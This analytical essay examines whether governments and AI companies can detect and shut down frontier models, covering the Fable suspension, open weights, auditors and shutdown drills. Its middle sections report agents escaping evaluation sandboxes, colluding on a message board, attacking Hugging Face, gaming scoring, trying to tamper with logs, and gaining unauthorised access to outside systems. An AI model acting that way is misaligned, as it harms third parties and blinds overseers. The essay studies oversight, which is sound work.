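*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have to finish the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for completing that work.

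None of the three texts requires a company to prove that it can shut a model down. The EU's AI Act will require a stop function for high-risk systems, but not for advanced models as such.

Trump nevertheless told the public that the Accord "really is a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a poll shortly before the signing, 73% of Americans were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll did not measure whether the Accord reassured them.

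### Eighteen days without Fable

The best test so far of withdrawing a model came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

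The government could not shut the model down directly, so it needed Anthropic to cooperate under legal threat. Rozenshtein thinks the order probably relied on export control rules that let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

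Its legal authority was plausible but uncertain. Export controls apply most clearly to model weights, but a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers. It is much less clear that a foreign customer who queries an American server is receiving an export. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it.

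The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. According to CEPA, a think tank, Anthropic said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum and no genuine request to cooperate.

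The government first relaxed its restrictions on Mythos, then on Fable. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence for either model, ending what Cybersecurity News (2026) called an 18-day standoff. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Free Press Journal. Anthropic also said that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", which, if true of the old ones, makes the case for withdrawing the model look weaker.

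The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening, but the conditions were favourable. Anthropic had launched Fable only three days earlier, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and its older models remained available. A model that hospitals and banks had spent a year building into their systems would be much harder to withdraw. Anthropic also complied at once even though it disagreed, whereas another company might have gone to court first.

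The order is weaker evidence that anyone will use the power well. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was political, but the lack of published criteria makes that easier to suspect.

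Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it follows a fair and transparent process set by law. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should create such a process. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Without the published framework, the public can know that officials are able to shut down a model but not when they would do so.

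The ability to shut down a model gives some customers a reason for distrust. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a person in the technology industry said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the US government could cut them off. A bank in Singapore might be glad that someone could withdraw a dangerous model, but not that a foreign government could do so suddenly and without explanation.

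### Copies that nobody can withdraw

A bank with this worry could choose an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Neither the developer nor its government could then turn the model off remotely, so shutting down hosted models may encourage some customers to move to open-weight ones.

Meta, for instance, could stop distributing Llama 4, the open-weight model behind the dermatology system discussed earlier, but this would not disable the copies people already have. A government could order companies within its borders to delete theirs, but it would have to find them first, and it would have little power over copies abroad. The order that withdrew Fable worked because every customer depended on servers that Anthropic or its partners ran.

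The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that open-weight providers may use different safeguards from those who offer a model through their own service. A company that publishes a model's weights has to discover dangers before release, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards as a hosting company can.

For open-weight models, the Seoul promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous matters more than a promise of shutdown, because the developer cannot control a model after publishing its weights. A developer can also lose the ability to shut down a hosted model if someone steals its weights. The Seoul commitments include investing in the protection of unreleased weights, which does more to preserve that ability than a faster shutdown mechanism would.

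Open weights have advantages, including privacy and independence from a single supplier. A bank that uses an open-weight model controls its own copy and can stop using it at any time, but it cannot stop a criminal from using another copy. A developer who says that users of an open-weight model remain "in control" is describing only their control over their own copies.

### Agents that kept going for days

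Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can halt an agent, and two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest that companies can be slow to notice.

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them from reaching other systems or one another, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

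*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a cheat that succeeded throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. If they had altered the logs, staff who relied on them might have taken longer to discover the cheating.

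The incident, as OpenAI defined it, lasted from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, so staff had noticed by then at the latest. The break-in took several days, a long time for software that needed four hours to devise a general cheat. The ability to shut the model down instantly would have made little difference until someone used it.

Halting individual agents might not have been enough either. OpenAI reported that on 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers and retrieve private grading code. When agents can leave instructions and tools for one another, staff have to find and remove those as well. In late August, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

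After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had found similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models in cybersecurity tests reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one.

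Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing transcripts of completed tests. Its staff apparently did not know about the break-ins as they happened, so they had no reason to stop the agents. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff had causal power but not epistemic access.

Anthropic had used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. People could not have done this by hand, since spending one minute on each transcript would take about eight million hours, or a year's work for 4,000 people.

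Software can read that many transcripts, but it must almost never flag a harmless one. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless transcript in a million, staff would get about 480 false alarms along with the four real cases. Staff could handle these in a review after the fact, but it is harder when someone has to decide within minutes whether to stop a running agent.

Anthropic deliberately ran these tests without the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models, so the incidents don't show that an ordinary customer's agent would do the same. But one would expect the closest supervision during a test of dangerous abilities.

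The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. In this case, the testers had intended the model to have internet access. A human reviewer reportedly caught an attempt by the agent, which is limited evidence that people can still help when they are monitoring the relevant activity.

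In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

### Who answers for an agent that nobody stopped

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Two organisations had already brought a class action over the same incident. Duball reports that they accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law on computer access, and argue that its agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company.

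Tesla can blame a driver who fails to supervise her car, but no customer was supervising OpenAI's agents. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and was responsible for monitoring it. This makes it harder to shift the blame to a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, although a company could still try to blame a junior employee who configured a sandbox.

If a court agrees that the break-in was foreseeable, companies will have reason to prove that someone was watching their agents, not just that someone could have stopped them. The plaintiffs may find support in a New York Times report, which Duball summarises, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack. But no court has yet decided whether OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and an incident can look more foreseeable in hindsight.

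### What investors learn

Companies describe these risks more frankly when they sell shares. In its June statement, Anthropic told the public that it used "thorough monitoring to quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks" on Fable's safeguards. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, it warned investors that its models' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm". It said that errors, misalignment or security exploits might have "real-world consequences", and that the company could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball quotes these passages, drawing partly on a Reuters report.

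The two statements don't contradict each other, because the June one was about customers trying to bypass the safeguards on a hosted model, while the warning to investors covered a much wider range of failures. But someone who read only the June statement would expect Anthropic to catch problems quickly. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered in old transcripts better fit the prospectus, which would lead readers to expect some problems to cause harm before they were caught.

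American securities law helps explain the difference. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a false or misleading statement or omits something important. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. A company has a much better defence if it clearly warned about a risk that later came true, so adding a warning costs it little and may save it a lot of money.

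An ordinary public statement carries less legal risk, but still some. Regulators can challenge misleading advertising, as California did in its case against Tesla. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors may also be able to sue over misleading statements to the press, but they would usually have to prove that the company knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

The same incentive makes risk warnings less informative than they look. Lawyers have good reason to list everything that could go wrong, even things they consider very unlikely, so a warning about autonomous agents doesn't mean that Anthropic expects a disaster. Warnings can also be too vague, and courts have held that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. The public would learn more from a figure, such as how long staff took to notice each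 of the four break-ins, than from either kind of statement.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can obtain such figures only if a company gives them access. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", Trump said when he announced the Accord, according to Duball. Two companies have started to try giving outsiders this access.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced a similar programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

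Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight. The comparison with bank examiners is generous, because examiners work for a regulator and banks cannot refuse them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. If METR's staff found that Anthropic could not reliably stop its agents, they could say so publicly, but they could not order the company to stop using the agents.

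Investigators' time is also limited. According to Anthropic, METR's separate agreement to investigate the four break-ins initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days. Even if each had spent eight hours a day only reading, they would have had about seven minutes between them for each of the 1,200 agents. They still learned a lot that could not have been in OpenAI's first announcement, and they wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

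METR wants much more access for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, it thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes, which could be expensive. It considers narrower investigations useful too, because they can give the public basic facts sooner.

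Checking a promise that a model can be shut down could be simpler than explaining why an agent misbehaved. An evaluator with inside access could start a harmless agent that breaks a rule, without warning the monitoring staff, and measure how long they take to notice it and then to stop it. The evaluator could also check whether any programs the agent had started were still running afterward. A second drill could measure how long the company needs to withdraw a little-used model from every service that offers it, including those of its cloud partners.

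As with errors planted in a doctor's work, staff may learn to recognise the drills. The drills also can't test the recall of downloaded weights, because there is no way to recall them. But the drills would replace a general assurance with a number that the company, a regulator or a customer could compare from year to year.

Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors could run these drills. Their task under the Accord is to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", wording that could cover timing a shutdown but does not require it.
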